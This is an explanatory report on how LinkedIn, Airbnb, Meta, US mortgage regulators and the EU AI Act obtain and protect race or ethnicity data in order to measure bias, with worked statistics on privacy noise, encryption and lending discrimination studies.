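People who answer such a survey differ from those who don't. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the system, cites an analysis based only on survey answers, in which 34.6% of White members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles. In a random sample of US members, whose race was mostly guessed, the figures were 23.3% and 21.9%. Wrong guesses can't explain why both figures are lower, because they move people between groups without changing how many are senior. Unless the two analyses defined seniority differently, members who volunteer their race are about one and a half times as likely to be senior as US members overall.

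The gap between White and Black members was nearly the same in both analyses, at 1.2 and 1.4 points, but LinkedIn could not assume the analyses would agree this closely for every outcome.

LinkedIn tried to correct the sample with propensity scores, which use other information about each member to estimate their chance of answering. If 10% of senior members and 5% of junior members answer, each senior volunteer counts as 10 members and each junior volunteer as 20. This removes bias due to seniority, but not bias due to anything LinkedIn hasn't recorded, such as whether a member feels that recruiters ignore them. According to Osoba and colleagues, the corrected estimates were right about direction but unreliable about size, which LinkedIn needed to decide what to fix. LinkedIn would also have needed a new correction for every AI system it tested.

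LinkedIn also considered guessing race from members' affiliations, but did not want to assign anyone a race. Another early design would have added noise to the survey answers and stored them encrypted. Staff would have had to decrypt identifiable records to analyse them, and the company would have kept a permanent table with deliberately false races attached to some members. LinkedIn decided instead to generate race probabilities afresh for each test and delete them afterwards. Members can opt out in their privacy settings.

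### Noise on the volunteered answers

The system divides the work between a fairness team, which prepares the race data, and a product team, which holds the results of the AI system under test. The fairness team first adds noise to the survey answers by randomised response, a technique from a 1965 paper on survey methods. With k categories,

P(answer stays the same) = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

P(answer changes to one particular other category) = 1 / (e^ε + k − 1)

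ε sets the privacy level, and a smaller ε means more noise. LinkedIn uses six categories and ε = 4.5, so e^ε is about 90. An answer stays the same with probability 90/95 (94.7%) and changes to each of the other five categories with probability 1/95 (1.05%), so about one answer in 19 is false.

Randomised response provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 4.5, that factor is about 90, which is a weak guarantee. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a member was Black, and then saw "Black" in the noisy table, would raise that estimate to 91%. Lowering ε to 1 would strengthen the guarantee but leave only 35% of answers unchanged. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 is high and also rely on the system's other protections.

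The noise makes labels least reliable for small groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 volunteers are Native American. About 95 of them keep that label, but about 104 of the other 9,900 (1.05%) receive it by chance, so more than half of the people recorded as Native American are not. Because the error rate is known, an analyst could correct the final totals. Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed this correction as future work, and the 2026 design does not appear to include it.

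The fairness team then adds BISG probabilities based on surname and ZIP code. The team does not seem to tune BISG with the survey answers, since Osoba and colleagues list this as future work. Finally, the team lowers any probability above 82.5% to just below that level and spreads the difference over the other groups. Otherwise, a probability of 100% would reveal who had answered the survey.

This cap also makes the volunteered labels less useful. Suppose every member of two equally large groups had answered truthfully, and the true gap between them was 20 points. If each person counts for 82.5% in their own group and 17.5% in the other, the weighted estimator gives a gap of 13 points, even before the noise has any effect.

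### Matching and adding without reading

The two teams use one kind of encryption to match members and another to add up their results. The first gives the same output whichever team encrypts first. As a toy example, suppose a member's ID is 5 and encrypting means raising it to a secret power, 3 for one team and 2 for the other. Then 5³ = 125 and 125² = 15,625, while 5² = 25 and 25³ = 15,625. The teams can therefore recognise the same member in both tables without showing each other the ID. (LinkedIn's version uses points on an elliptic curve, where working backwards without the key is infeasible.)

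The second kind, additive homomorphic encryption, lets a team add encrypted numbers together, or multiply them by known ones, without being able to read them. A test runs as follows:

1. The fairness team encrypts the member IDs and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team encrypts those IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back. Without the shuffle, the fairness team could tell from the row order which members the product team had data on.
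3. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and results and sends them over.
4. The fairness team encrypts these IDs a second time, matches the two tables and deletes all the IDs.
5. The fairness team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to compute encrypted totals for each group.
6. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get each group's rate.

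Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being Black, and the AI system made an error on the first and third. The probabilities for those two members add up to 0.8, and the probabilities for all three add up to 1.0, so the estimated error rate for Black members is 80%. Encrypted numbers can't be divided, so the fairness team multiplies both totals by the same random number and sends them separately. If that number is 37, the product team sees 29.6 and 37, and can calculate the rate without learning either original total.

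The teams delete their keys and all member-level data as they go. Someone could still learn about one person by running a test on 1,000 members, repeating it without that person and comparing the totals. LinkedIn therefore requires approval for each new measurement, sets a minimum number of records and prohibits repeating a test with only a few members changed.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues report that the system could process two tables of 20 million rows in under an hour. The main difficulty was software testing, which cost at least ten times as much as it would have for a system run by a single team.

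### Checking the arithmetic and the guesses

To check the encrypted calculations, Osoba and colleagues simulated 40,000 ranked lists with known differences in relevance between neighbouring positions. The system reproduced all nine differences to within 0.0003, which confirmed the arithmetic. But the simulated race probabilities were unrelated to the results, so every group had the same true differences. The test therefore probably would not have revealed an error that attached race probabilities to the wrong people.

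LinkedIn checked the guesses against the survey answers using cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the person's stated race. A probability of 80% scores 0.22 and one of 10% scores 2.30, so lower is better. Adding first names to BISG made no meaningful difference. Using first names and surnames without ZIP codes gave a slightly better score overall but did worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept standard BISG. The check covered only people who had answered the survey, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the guesses are for the other 94%.

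### The two measured results

The first production test concerned a system that ranks members, and asked whether it placed some groups too low. It compared the relevance y of neighbouring candidates, which LinkedIn observes after the ranking:

LOT(a, b) = Σ (yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁) × P(Rᵢ = a) × P(Rᵢ₊₁ = b) / Σ P(Rᵢ = a) × P(Rᵢ₊₁ = b)

LOT stands for listwise outcome test, and Rᵢ is the race of the candidate in position i. A negative value means that members of group b turned out to be more relevant than the members of group a placed just above them, which suggests that the system ranks group b too low. To have enough pairs, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else. It found no statistically significant negative difference in the top six positions. Combining racial groups could hide a disadvantage that affects only one of them.

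The second system recommends items to members, apparently jobs. LinkedIn measured how well it ranked those items for members of six racial groups, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant items came first. The groups' 96% confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn recorded low bias for this system too. But every group scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data, which would be impossible if the six groups together included everyone in that data. This is probably because LinkedIn had excluded members outside the US and in some states with stricter privacy laws.

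These results are weak evidence that the systems are fair. Osoba and colleagues do not give the estimated differences or the widths of the confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large a disparity the tests would have missed. The intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in the race guesses. Members whose surname and ZIP code reveal little about their race count almost equally in every group, which shrinks the measured gaps. The cap on confident guesses shrinks them too.

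The overlap rule also lets some significant differences pass. Suppose one group scores 0.50 and another 0.53, each with a margin of error of 0.02. The intervals overlap between 0.51 and 0.52. But if the two estimates are independent, the margin of error on their difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or 0.028, so a difference of 0.03 is significant. A stricter rule reduces false alarms when there are 15 pairs of groups to compare, but it also makes a system more likely to pass when there is less data, because the intervals are wider.

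### What encryption leaves unsolved

Encryption leaves no permanent table of guessed races for a hacker to steal, and it lets a product team learn how its system treats a group without learning any member's race. But it only performs the weighted estimator's calculation in secret, so it cannot correct a wrong label or supply a missing one.

LinkedIn's labels have several weaknesses. The surname and location tables come from the 2010 census, when someone aged 25 in 2026 was about nine. Other researchers have found BISG less accurate for younger people, possibly because the tables are old. The six categories are coarse and don't include a Middle Eastern or North African category, which the US government added to its own standard in 2024.

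LinkedIn's system involves no outside party, which Osoba and colleagues list among its differences from earlier systems, so no data leaves the company. But both teams work for LinkedIn, which chooses what to test and publish. LinkedIn also has the surnames, ZIP codes and survey answers, so it could produce the guesses again for another purpose. The encryption keeps data from individual teams but doesn't prevent the company from breaking its own rules.

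Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* reports a similar conclusion from experts who discussed Apple's method for checking its digital ID feature for bias. Apple analysed demographic data on users' own phones, added noise and kept the data for 90 days. The experts considered these protections useful but not enough to address the risks of collecting demographic data, which include misclassification and unexpected uses. Apple asked users to opt in, whereas LinkedIn includes members unless they opt out. Opting in gives people more control but brings back the problem of unrepresentative volunteers.

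### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb began measuring racial differences in bookings in 2020, after guests reported that hosts had rejected them because of their race. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains that an outside partner guesses each guest's race from a profile photo and first name. The aim is to record perceived race, which suits this purpose better than self-reported race because a host who discriminates acts on the race they perceive.

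Airbnb keeps the guesses only in anonymised form. It makes the booking records less precise until several guests share each combination of acceptances and rejections, a condition called k-anonymity. It then alters some of the guessed races so that each set of identical records contains more than one race. Encryption prevents Airbnb from linking the partner's guesses to named guests. The anonymisation raises the smallest change a study can reliably detect by up to 20%. To make up for that, Airbnb would need up to 44% more data, since precision improves with the square root of the sample size.

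In 2021, Airbnb guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts, compared with 94.1% for those perceived as White. Fortune (2022) reports that these figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), so the gap narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.4. The relative difference in failure rates shrank less. Attempts by guests perceived as Black were about 46% more likely to fail than those by guests perceived as White in 2021, and about 37% more likely in 2023.

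Airbnb credits several changes, including easier access to bookings that need no host approval. The measurements also showed that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews, so the company made it easier for people travelling with others to get reviews. In December 2024 it said it would keep measuring, but it is unclear whether the project still runs in 2026.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

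Meta uses guessed race to change who sees an ad, as well as to measure the outcome. A June 2022 settlement required this for housing ads, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the launch in January 2023 and plans to extend this to job and credit ads.

Meta holds the data and guesses race itself with BISG. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, refers to a 50% threshold, which suggests that Meta assigns people to groups instead of using the probabilities directly. The system compares each group's share of an ad's impressions (the times it appeared) with the group's share among people eligible to see it:

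variance = ½ × Σ over groups of | eligible share − delivered share |

If the eligible audience is half men and half women but men receive 40% of impressions, the variance is 10%. Meta then changes its bids for ad space to bring the shares closer together. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 81% must have a racial variance of at most 10%.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring only one ad in each pair as housing. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter register, so the results did not depend on Meta's guesses of race. Racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 ads without the system and was below 10% in all 18 with it. The researchers did not know Meta's target shares, so they used the average for the ads under the system, which makes those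 ads look closer to target. Even so, guessed labels seem to have been good enough to change who saw the ads.

On average, ads under the system reached 9.8% fewer people, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product ad, both groups saw it less, an example of levelling down. The system also had a much weaker effect when the researchers declared that ad as a job or credit offer. Black users then received 55% to 60% of impressions, compared with 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it as housing and 60% to 65% without the system.

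The targets are part of the problem. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal impressions for both sexes. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that Meta should count people instead, and objects that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations such as race and sex. Meta could also meet the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads, which received 79% of all impressions in Imana and colleagues' sample of political ads.

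Guidehouse provides outside scrutiny that LinkedIn's system lacks, but it works from totals that Meta supplies and cannot see individual records. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

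## Mortgage lending in the United States: labels recorded by law

Since 1990, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) has required US mortgage lenders to collect and report the race of people who apply for loans, whether or not anyone suspects the lender of discriminating. LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta, by contrast, largely decided for themselves how to find out about their users' race.

Congress passed the Act in 1975, after community activists complained of redlining, the refusal of banks to lend in certain parts of a city. At first lenders reported only how many loans they made in each place. A 1989 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found 24% fewer new mortgages, relative to the number of owner-occupied homes, in Black neighbourhoods than in White ones, after allowing for income and wealth. But nobody could tell from the loan counts whether banks were turning people away or fewer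 people were applying, as *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) explains.

Congress amended the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1989 to make lenders report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether they approved the loan. The first results came out in October 1991. Lenders had rejected Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants, and in Boston they had rejected high-income minority applicants more often than low-income White applicants.

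### How lenders collect the labels

Under the current instructions, in the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, a lender must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex and explain why it is asking. Applicants may decline, and the lender's next step then depends on how they applied.

| Application | If the applicant declines |
|---|---|
| In person or by video | The lender enters ethnicity, race and sex from the person's appearance or surname, and reports that it did so |
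| By post, by telephone or online without video | The lender reports that the applicant did not provide the information |

HMDA data use two ethnic categories (Hispanic or Latino, and not Hispanic or Latino) and five racial ones. Applicants can also give more detail, such as Mexican or Vietnamese, but a lender who infers ethnicity or race from appearance or surname may use only the broad categories. Banks with assets of $59 million or less do not have to collect HMDA data in 2026, according to the CFPB.

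For years the public records showed who got a loan but little about what it cost. They have identified high-cost loans only since 2004, according to Campen's testimony on lending in Greater Boston. For first mortgages, these are loans with an annual percentage rate at least three percentage points above the interest rate on US government bonds of the same maturity.

### The Boston study

Lenders responded to the 1991 figures by saying that the records left out the most important factors, such as credit history and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The Boston Fed therefore asked the 131 lenders in the area that had received at least 25 applications in 1990 for 38 more facts about each of their Black and Hispanic applicants and about a random sample of 3,300 White applicants. The final sample had 722 minority applicants and 2,340 White ones. The researchers combined Black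 and Hispanic applicants because there were too few Hispanic applicants to analyse separately.

The lenders' objection had some merit. Among approved applicants, 23% of minority borrowers had a poor credit history, compared with 15% of White borrowers. The typical minority borrower in this group borrowed 85% of the home's value, and the typical White borrower 77%. The extra facts also predicted lending decisions far better than the HMDA record, which contained only race, sex, income and loan amount.

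| Debt payments as a share of income | Actual rejection rate | Predicted from HMDA record | Predicted with extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% or less | 9.9% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| 36% to 40% | 14.4% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 40% | 38.8% | 16.2% | 32.3% |

Lenders had rejected 28% of the minority applicants in the sample and 10% of the White applicants, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. After allowing for the extra facts about applicants' finances, jobs and neighbourhoods, the ratio fell to about 1.6 to 1. Minority applicants with the same characteristics as the White applicants would have been rejected 17% of the time, against 11% for White applicants. The extra facts thus explained about two thirds of the gap in percentage points.

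The model behind these figures is a logit regression, which predicts the probability p of rejection from

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + 0.68 × M

The x's are the facts about the applicant and the property, and M is 1 for a minority applicant and 0 for a White one. Since e^0.68 is 1.97, being Black or Hispanic nearly doubled the odds of rejection. A strong applicant's chance of rejection might rise only from 2% to 4%, but a borderline applicant's would rise from 50% to 66%.

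Munnell and colleagues thought the problem came from lenders' discretion. More than four in five borrowers had some blemish on their records, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook the flaws of White applicants. Minority applicants with unblemished records had a 97% chance of approval. The logit formula automatically produces a larger effect for borderline cases, so the main result is not independent evidence for this explanation. But Bostic (1996), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, re-examined the study and found significant racial differences only among marginal applicants.

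This kind of discrimination is very hard to detect by examining one lender at a time. An examiner who reviews a rejected application will usually find some flaw that could justify the decision, and most lenders have too few minority applicants to show a pattern. The researchers found the Boston pattern only when they pooled applications from many lenders, which they could do because every lender had recorded race the same way.

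### The criticisms and the replies

Browne and Tootell, two of the study's researchers, answered their critics in 1995. The most persistent objection was that if lenders hold minority applicants to a higher standard, those who get loans should default less often than White borrowers. Critics pointed to similar foreclosure rates in White and minority neighbourhoods. Browne and Tootell replied with an invented example in which lenders accept White applicants with up to a 5% chance of default, but minority applicants only up to 4%.

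| Chance of default | White applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 20% | 5% |
| 1–2% | 25% | 15% |
| 2–3% | 15% | 30% |
| 3–4% | 15% | 20% |
| 4–5% | 15% | 15%, all rejected |
| Over 5% | 10%, all rejected | 15%, all rejected |
| Default rate of approved borrowers | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Lenders in this example discriminate, yet the minority borrowers they approve default slightly more often, because fewer of them are very safe. The foreclosure figures were also a poor guide to race, because they described neighbourhoods rather than borrowers, and more than half of the study's minority applicants planned to buy in mostly White areas.

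A second group of critics looked for facts the study had left out, such as the lenders' answers to a survey question about whether the applicant's credit history met their guidelines. Adding this answer reduced the effect of race, but the effect remained significant at the 1% level. Browne and Tootell objected that lenders had answered the question after deciding on the loan, and had apparently marked some rejected applicants with almost no credit problems as failing the guidelines. Controlling for the answer therefore partly controls for the decision itself. The life insurers' proposal in Colorado to control for the output of the insurer's own model has the same flaw.

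Other economists argued that applicants who expect a rejection might offer a larger down payment. The size of the loan and the lender's decision would then influence each other, which could bias the estimate for race. Browne and Tootell doubted that many people had the money to do this, since the median household that had bought a home within the previous two years held only $1,036 in liquid assets. The effect of race remained significant after a statistical adjustment for the problem.

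The argument about data errors is harder to dismiss. Reason's *Regulation* (1994) reports that the economist David Horne found errors in 58% of the applications that lenders had rejected but the model predicted they would approve. This rate can't be applied to the whole dataset, because a wrongly recorded income or debt is one reason the model would mispredict a lender's decision. But by Browne and Tootell's account, the applicants rejected because of their race made up less than 10% of minority applicants, or at most about 70 people, so a few dozen errors in the same direction could substantially affect the finding of discrimination.

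Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, found that the evidence of discrimination disappeared once they removed the worst irregularities. Browne and Tootell had argued that most of the supposed errors were not errors, and that the real ones did not affect the results. Discarding odd-looking records can hide discrimination, because a qualified applicant whom a lender rejected for their race also looks odd in the data. The Boston Fed was not the lenders' main regulator and could not open the loan files to check.

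The study nevertheless changed how federal supervisors examine lenders, according to Browne and Tootell, who think it probably also encouraged the Justice Department to pursue lending discrimination more vigorously. Yezer (2010), in *A Review of Statistical Problems in the Measurement of Mortgage Market Discrimination*, reports that lenders have since automated underwriting with statistical models of default. A model may leave less room for a loan officer's discretion, but outsiders still need labels to compare its decisions by race. Yezer also argues that researchers overlooked serious statistical errors and repeated them in what became the conventional way of measuring discrimination.

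The dispute over missing facts also continues. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (Chernin, Oka and Oswald, 2025) gives the example of a lender that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy. Suppose that 4% of White applicants and 12% of Black applicants have one, and that the lender rejects 5% of everybody else. It then rejects 8.8% of White applicants and 16.4% of Black applicants, although it applies the same rule to everyone. An analyst who can't see bankruptcies might mistake this gap for unequal treatment. Group labels reveal the gap, but explaining it requires other data.

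### Missing, guessed and broad labels

Under the rule for applicants who decline to state their race, a record may contain the race the applicant stated, the lender's guess, or no race at all. If one applicant in ten declines, a lender that sees everyone in person will report no missing labels, while one that works entirely online will be missing 10%. The share of records without race can therefore grow as applications move online, even if applicants are as willing to answer as before.

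In the first section's example, missing labels left even the direction of the gap in doubt. Sometimes they leave only its size in doubt. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applications, all from White or Black applicants:

| Recorded race | Applications | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8,000 | 800 (10%) |
| Black | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |
| Missing | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

The recorded gap is 18 points. If, among the people without a label, the 150 rejected were all Black and the 850 approved were all White, the true gap would be about 28 points. In the opposite case, it would be about 3.5 points.

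Lenders' guesses fill some of these gaps but introduce errors. A loan officer who guesses from surname uses less information than BISG, which also uses address. One who guesses from appearance records the race they perceive. Perceived race may be the better measure for testing whether that officer discriminated, as Airbnb argued about its hosts, but it's less useful for learning how people who describe themselves as Black fare across all lenders. Lenders must mark the labels they guessed, so an analyst can check whether leaving them out changes the result.

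Even ordinary records contain errors. When the Boston lenders rechecked their files, one suburban bank found that 51 applicants it had reported as Hispanic were White. Those applicants made up more than 4% of all the minority applicants the Boston Fed had asked about.

The five racial categories are coarse, like LinkedIn's, and the detailed ones cover only applicants who chose to fill them in. An analyst comparing Vietnamese and Indian applicants therefore has to leave out everyone whose race a lender entered from appearance or surname.

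### Cost, privacy and proposed exemptions

The Boston study gives an early estimate of cost. Sixteen of the 131 lenders tracked the time and expense of finding the extra facts, and reported about an hour and $30 per loan, or roughly $135,000 for the whole sample. Lenders had to search old files for 38 items, so recording race at the time of application should cost much less.

HMDA reporting as a whole is a bigger burden. The CFPB (2026) estimated that it takes 136 respondents 1,510,960 hours a year, or about 11,100 hours each, which is the work of five or six full-time employees. The estimate covers every item lenders must report, of which race is only one.

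Lenders object on privacy grounds that someone could combine the public records with other data, a concern that Financial Services Perspectives (2026) also describes. Property records often name the buyer, so anyone who matched a loan to a house might learn the borrower's race and income. To prevent this, the Boston Fed removed the lender, the census tract and the applicant's occupation from the data it released to other researchers, and its regressions gave virtually identical results without those details. But researchers could not use the released data to study redlining without the census tract.

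President Trump took up both objections in an executive order of 13 March 2026, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*. He told the CFPB to consider exempting more of the smaller banks, defined as those with assets under $100 billion, and to consider excluding inquiries from HMDA. He also asked for better privacy protection and cheaper reporting. The order did not itself change the reporting rules.

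A wider exemption could remove many applications from the public data. In the Boston study, smaller lenders made up 95% of institutions and received half of the minority applications. CFPB rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately require mortgage lenders to ask about race, so exempt banks might still hold the labels, but outsiders could no longer compare the results. Leaving out inquiries would make it harder to detect lenders that discourage people before they apply, a practice that already worried examiners in 1992.

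NCRC (2026), a coalition of more than 700 organisations that promote fair lending, told the CFPB that it strongly supported continued collection of data under the Act and was among the most intensive users of the records.

### Extending the duty to small businesses

For most other kinds of credit, the law still bars lenders from asking about race. Congress made an exception for small-business loans in section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The section requires lenders to report applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or minorities. Its stated purposes are to help enforce fair lending laws and to show where such businesses lack credit. More than 16 years later, the requirement to collect the data has yet to take effect.

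The CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking* describes the delay. The agency proposed a rule in September 2021 and issued it on 30 March 2023. To address the fear that recording race would influence lending decisions, the rule included provisions to shield some of the demographic data from the staff who make them. Lenders sued in three jurisdictions, and the courts suspended the deadlines for participants in the suits. Congress voted to cancel the rule, but President Biden vetoed the resolution, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026).

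The CFPB then postponed the deadlines for all lenders, so that those not involved in the lawsuits would not have to start before those that were. Under a schedule from October 2025, the largest lenders would have begun in July 2026 and the smallest in October 2027. CU Times' *CFPB Delays Small Business Lending Rule Compliance by One Year* (2025) reports that the delay gave credit unions and community lenders more time to prepare their systems, but that consumer advocates criticised it.

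On 1 May 2026 the CFPB replaced that schedule with a narrower rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* lists the main changes:

- It covers lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year, instead of 100.
- A business counts as small only if its annual revenue is $1 million or less.
- It excludes agricultural loans, loans of $1,000 or less, and merchant cash advances, in which a business sells part of its future revenue for cash.

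The CFPB says the changes will reduce complexity for lenders and improve data quality. The changes will also leave many smaller lenders out of the records. Because the rule dropped loan prices and reasons for rejection, analysts will often be unable to explain the gaps they find, as happened with the first mortgage records.

Lenders must comply from 1 January 2028, and the CFPB will receive the first reports in 2029, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule* (2026).

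## The EU AI Act: permission to process sensitive data for finding bias

Article 4a of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has since 27 July 2026 allowed organisations that build or use AI systems to process data on ethnicity, religion or health, under strict conditions, in order to find and correct bias. EU law contains no general duty comparable to the US requirement that mortgage lenders ask applicants about their race.

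### How a check for discrimination could break the law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing special category data unless a listed exception applies. Special categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing data. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can usually compare results for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules.

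EU law also forbids indirect discrimination, even when it is unintentional. An employer whose hiring tool disadvantages one ethnic group may therefore be breaking the law, and be unable to find out without data it is not allowed to process. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the GDPR had no specific EU-level exception for detecting bias. Employers can rarely rely on the consent exception. Another exception covers processing in the substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law, which the AI Act provides.

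### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it. Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias and to take measures against it. The original exception, Article 10(5), let those providers process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

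The exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) notes that this excluded employers that had bought a hiring tool and providers of systems outside the high-risk class. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), those providers had to either give up testing for bias on sensitive attributes or argue that their own systems were high-risk.

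The European Commission proposed a wider exception on 19 November 2025. According to IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, the stated aim was to make it easier to comply with data protection law. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives the fuller reason that harmful bias can come from what a deployer does with a system and from systems outside the high-risk class. One example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and could shut some groups out of public services.

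| Who wants to process the data | Original Article 10(5) | Commission's proposal | Article 4a as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |

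The data protection authorities had asked for the return to "strictly necessary". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, they supported the wider exception in principle. They reasoned that processing sensitive data carries risks, but failing to detect bias may put more people at risk once the system is in use.

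They also wanted lawmakers to give examples of systems outside the high-risk class that would justify such processing, and to clarify whether the new article was meant to impose a duty. The final text does both. Their request to limit the exception, outside the high-risk class, to cases where the possible harm is "sufficiently serious" was less successful. Article 4a covers bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but sets no minimum severity.

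Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates the political agreement on the text to 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation deleted Article 10(5) on 27 July, six days before the article was due to apply, so the original exception never applied.

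### The conditions

Article 4a does not define "strictly necessary", but it sets six conditions, all of which an organisation must meet:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people can see the data. They must keep it confidential, and the organisation must control and document their access.
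- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The GDPR's other rules still apply. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) works through recruitment scenarios under the original exception, which had the same conditions. It concludes that an employer could reasonably assume it may use ethnicity data to correct a bias, but that using the same data for another purpose would break both the GDPR and the AI Act.

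Article 4a does not oblige anyone to look for bias, and its second paragraph expressly rules out such a duty for everyone except providers of high-risk systems. Article 10 will require those providers to look for bias, but the 2026 regulation postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A hiring tool already on the market when the duty starts is exempt until its design changes significantly, but if it is meant for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030. The permission to process sensitive data already applies, partly so that providers can prepare.

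### Testing a recruiter's screening tool for ethnicity

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year and uses a tool bought from a software company to shortlist applicants. The employer wants to know whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. It has the CVs, the tool's scores and the shortlists, but no record of anyone's ethnicity.

The first condition means that it must consider other data before it asks anyone. It could write pairs of synthetic CVs that are identical except for the name, and check whether the tool scores them differently. This would reveal a tool that reacts to names. But suppose the tool marks down career breaks. It shortlists 40% of applicants without a break and 10% of those with one, and 10% of majority applicants have had a break, compared with 30% of minority applicants. The shortlisting rates are then

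majority: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%

minority: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

The paired CVs would show no difference, because both have the same career history. Synthetic data could reveal the six-point gap only if whoever created it already knew how common career breaks were in each group, which requires real data. An employer in this position has a good case that it needs real applicants' ethnicity. Its case would be weaker if a national statistics office could supply totals by origin, as happened with Dutch student grants.

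Article 4a permits the employer to process ethnicity data, but the employer would still have to ask applicants for it, and nothing in the article obliges them to answer. The legal basis is the public interest instead of consent, so the employer need not prove that applicants consented freely, but this doesn't make nervous applicants more willing to disclose their ethnicity. Guessing ethnicity from names would probably not avoid the article's conditions, because a guess attached to an identifiable applicant is likely to count as special category data too.

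Suppose 4,000 applicants answer, 400 of them from the minority. The employer stores the answers under codes, apart from the recruitment files, and lets two analysts use them. They find that the tool shortlisted 124 of the 400 minority applicants (31%) and 1,332 of the other 3,600 (37%). The 95% margin of error on the six-point gap is 4.8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the people who answered may differ from those who did not.

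The gap does not prove illegal discrimination. He and his colleagues explain that European law has no fixed threshold like the American "80% rule", a rule of thumb that compares groups' selection rates. A court would consider the circumstances, including whether the employer had a legitimate reason to mark applicants down for career breaks and whether doing so was proportionate.

The employer probably needs the software company's help to correct the tool. The employer can pass on the totals and the finding about career breaks, but the ban on access by other parties prevents it from sending the applicants' ethnicity data. The company could instead send its testing software for the employer to run on its own computers. The preamble to the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), recommends technology that brings the algorithm to the data in this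 way.

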